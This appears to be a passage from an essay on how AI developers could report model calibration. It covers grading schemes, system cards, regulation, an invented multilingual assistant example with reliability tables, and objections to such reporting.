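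But a grade depends on the amount of data as well as on the forecasts. Suppose the true slope is 0.8, and the measured slope matches it. With very little data, the interval might run from −0.1 to 1.7, which gets a grade of 2. More data might narrow it to 0.45–1.15, a 3, and then to 0.55–1.05, a 5. Still more might narrow it to 0.7–0.9, a 4, so a developer could lose a "perfect" grade by collecting more data.

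The slope also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low overall. This didn't matter for Weisheimer and Palmer, who removed average errors before grading, but it matters for the 87 open conjectures, where the model's average stated chance was 62% and it solved 10%. A line through those five bands has a slope of about 0.8, with a rough 75% interval of 0.4 to 1.2. That earns a 3, "marginally useful", even though the model's confidence was 51 points too high on average.

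The labels would help users of AI models only if each stratum had its own label, with the average gap and the number of cases printed beside it.

### What AI developers publish now

Leading developers publish a long system card with each major model, but calibration gets little space in the tables of contents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a chapter on hallucinations, but its only subsection covers conversations that users had flagged, and no heading in the card's first nine chapters mentions calibration or confidence. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has the same hallucination subsection, so OpenAI at least repeats the test across models. In Bio-Probe, the test on unpublished experiments, a model does give probabilities, but the 21 outcomes are too few for a reliability diagram.

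OpenAI keeps a dated change log. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it expanded the alignment section to say which tests it had built after training. It also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A calibration report should include the same warning, preferably with a list of those settings.

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the company defines calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The summary also reports that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Calibration in this sense is reasonable to want from a model, but it isn't the same as stated probabilities matching how often the model is right. A model could decline to answer whenever it was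 unsure and still be right only 70% of the time when it said 90%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows why a report must identify the exact product. The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and security tasks. Results for Mythos on those subjects may therefore be of little use to a Fable user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors ten weeks later, so a report on the first pair would then need a new edition.

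The cards are also hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that after reviewing so many of them, he concentrates on what is new. If every card had a calibration table in the same format, readers could find changes without rereading the rest.

Official rules let developers decide much of what to report. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems (such as those that screen job applicants) must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, and must monitor the system after release. Users can't work out from a single accuracy percentage how often the system is right when it reports 90% confidence. In its voluntary 2023 risk framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to document how far their results apply beyond the conditions of development. Reporting results on held-out strata would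 be a good way to do that.

### An example

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' questions, tests it in English, and releases it in English, Spanish, Polish and Vietnamese. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A support agent who can't see the confidence judges the answer correct under the company's policies on that day |
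| Confidence | A percentage the model states after answering, corrected with a rule fitted to October–November emails, then rounded to 50%, 70% or 90% |
| Model | Version 3.2, default settings, released March 2 |
| Cases before release | 2,000 English questions drawn at random from December–January emails |
| Result | Average confidence 76.0%, right 75.3%, skill 12% |
| Held-out subject | 300 questions on refunds, which the company left out of the fitting: confidence 75%, right 66% |
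| Other languages | Not tested |
| Cases after release | 100 answers a week in each language, drawn at random for four weeks, with refusals counted separately |
| Reference for skill | Always stating the share of right answers in that language |
| Next edition | May 4, or before any change of version |

A buyer who read only the first result would expect good calibration everywhere. The report includes the entries on refunds and other languages to prevent this. Four weeks after release, the company adds a second table.

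| | English | Spanish | Polish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Answers checked | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Average confidence | 76% | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Right | 75% | 72% | 66% | 57% |
| Right at 50% confidence | 41 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 36 of 80 | 24 of 60 |
| Right at 70% confidence | 83 of 120 | 78 of 120 | 72 of 120 | 60 of 120 |
| Right at 90% confidence | 177 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 156 of 200 | 143 of 220 |
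| Reliability | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| Resolution | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Uncertainty | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.224 | 0.245 |
| Skill | 11% | 10% | 3% | −16% |

Weighted by use, the assistant's average confidence (76%) is close to its accuracy (73%), but when it shows Vietnamese customers 90% confidence, it is wrong 35% of the time. Accuracy rises with confidence in every language, so isotonic regression within each language would not merge any confidence levels. A separate correction for each language could bring confidence in line with accuracy without changing how answers in that language are ranked.

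The Spanish result is harder to interpret. If 200 answers at 90% confidence were independent and calibrated, between 86% and 94% should be right, and only 85% were. But the answers aren't independent, because many customers ask about the same delayed delivery or the same broken button. If this doubles the variance, the 200 answers give about as much information as 100 independent ones, the range widens to 84–96%, and the Spanish result falls inside it. The table also contains twelve comparisons, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant would have a 46% chance of at least one result falling outside its 95% range.

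The company should therefore hide the percentages from Vietnamese customers now, fit corrections for Vietnamese and Polish and test them on new answers, and keep checking Spanish before changing anything. When version 3.3 is ready, the company should run it and the current version on the same questions. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question gives a smaller error than comparing their averages, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

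### Objections

The checking in the example takes 20,800 judgements a year. At five minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job, and it would cost far more if doctors or lawyers had to do it. Large errors can be found with fewer answers. By the formula used earlier for rare events, it takes about 25 answers to notice that 90% really means 70%, compared with about 315 to notice that it means 85%. A small company would therefore do better to check 25 confident answers in each language than 400 in English.

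A developer could also choose strata that make the model look good, for example by merging Vietnamese into "other languages". Weather centres must all report on the same regions, such as the tropics, but AI developers have no obvious equivalent. They could instead publish their strata in advance, include every language above a stated share of use, and let an outsider draw the sample. A developer could still tune a model for the published list, so an auditor should keep a few strata secret.

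Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing the tables, which contain counts and percentages and reveal nothing about how the model works. Developers have good reason to keep the test questions private, since a later model might train on them, and they could report the share of use in broad ranges. They may still not want rivals to know that their model performs poorly in Vietnamese, but customers who use it in Vietnamese have a stronger claim to that information.

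The hardest objection to answer is that a report may give false reassurance. A neat diagram may persuade people to trust a model in uses that nobody tested, even with a warning further down the page. Putting "not tested" in the same table as the good results should help, as should an expiry date. A developer could test whether users take in the "not tested" entries by showing them the table and asking how much they would trust a 90% confidence figure in Polish.
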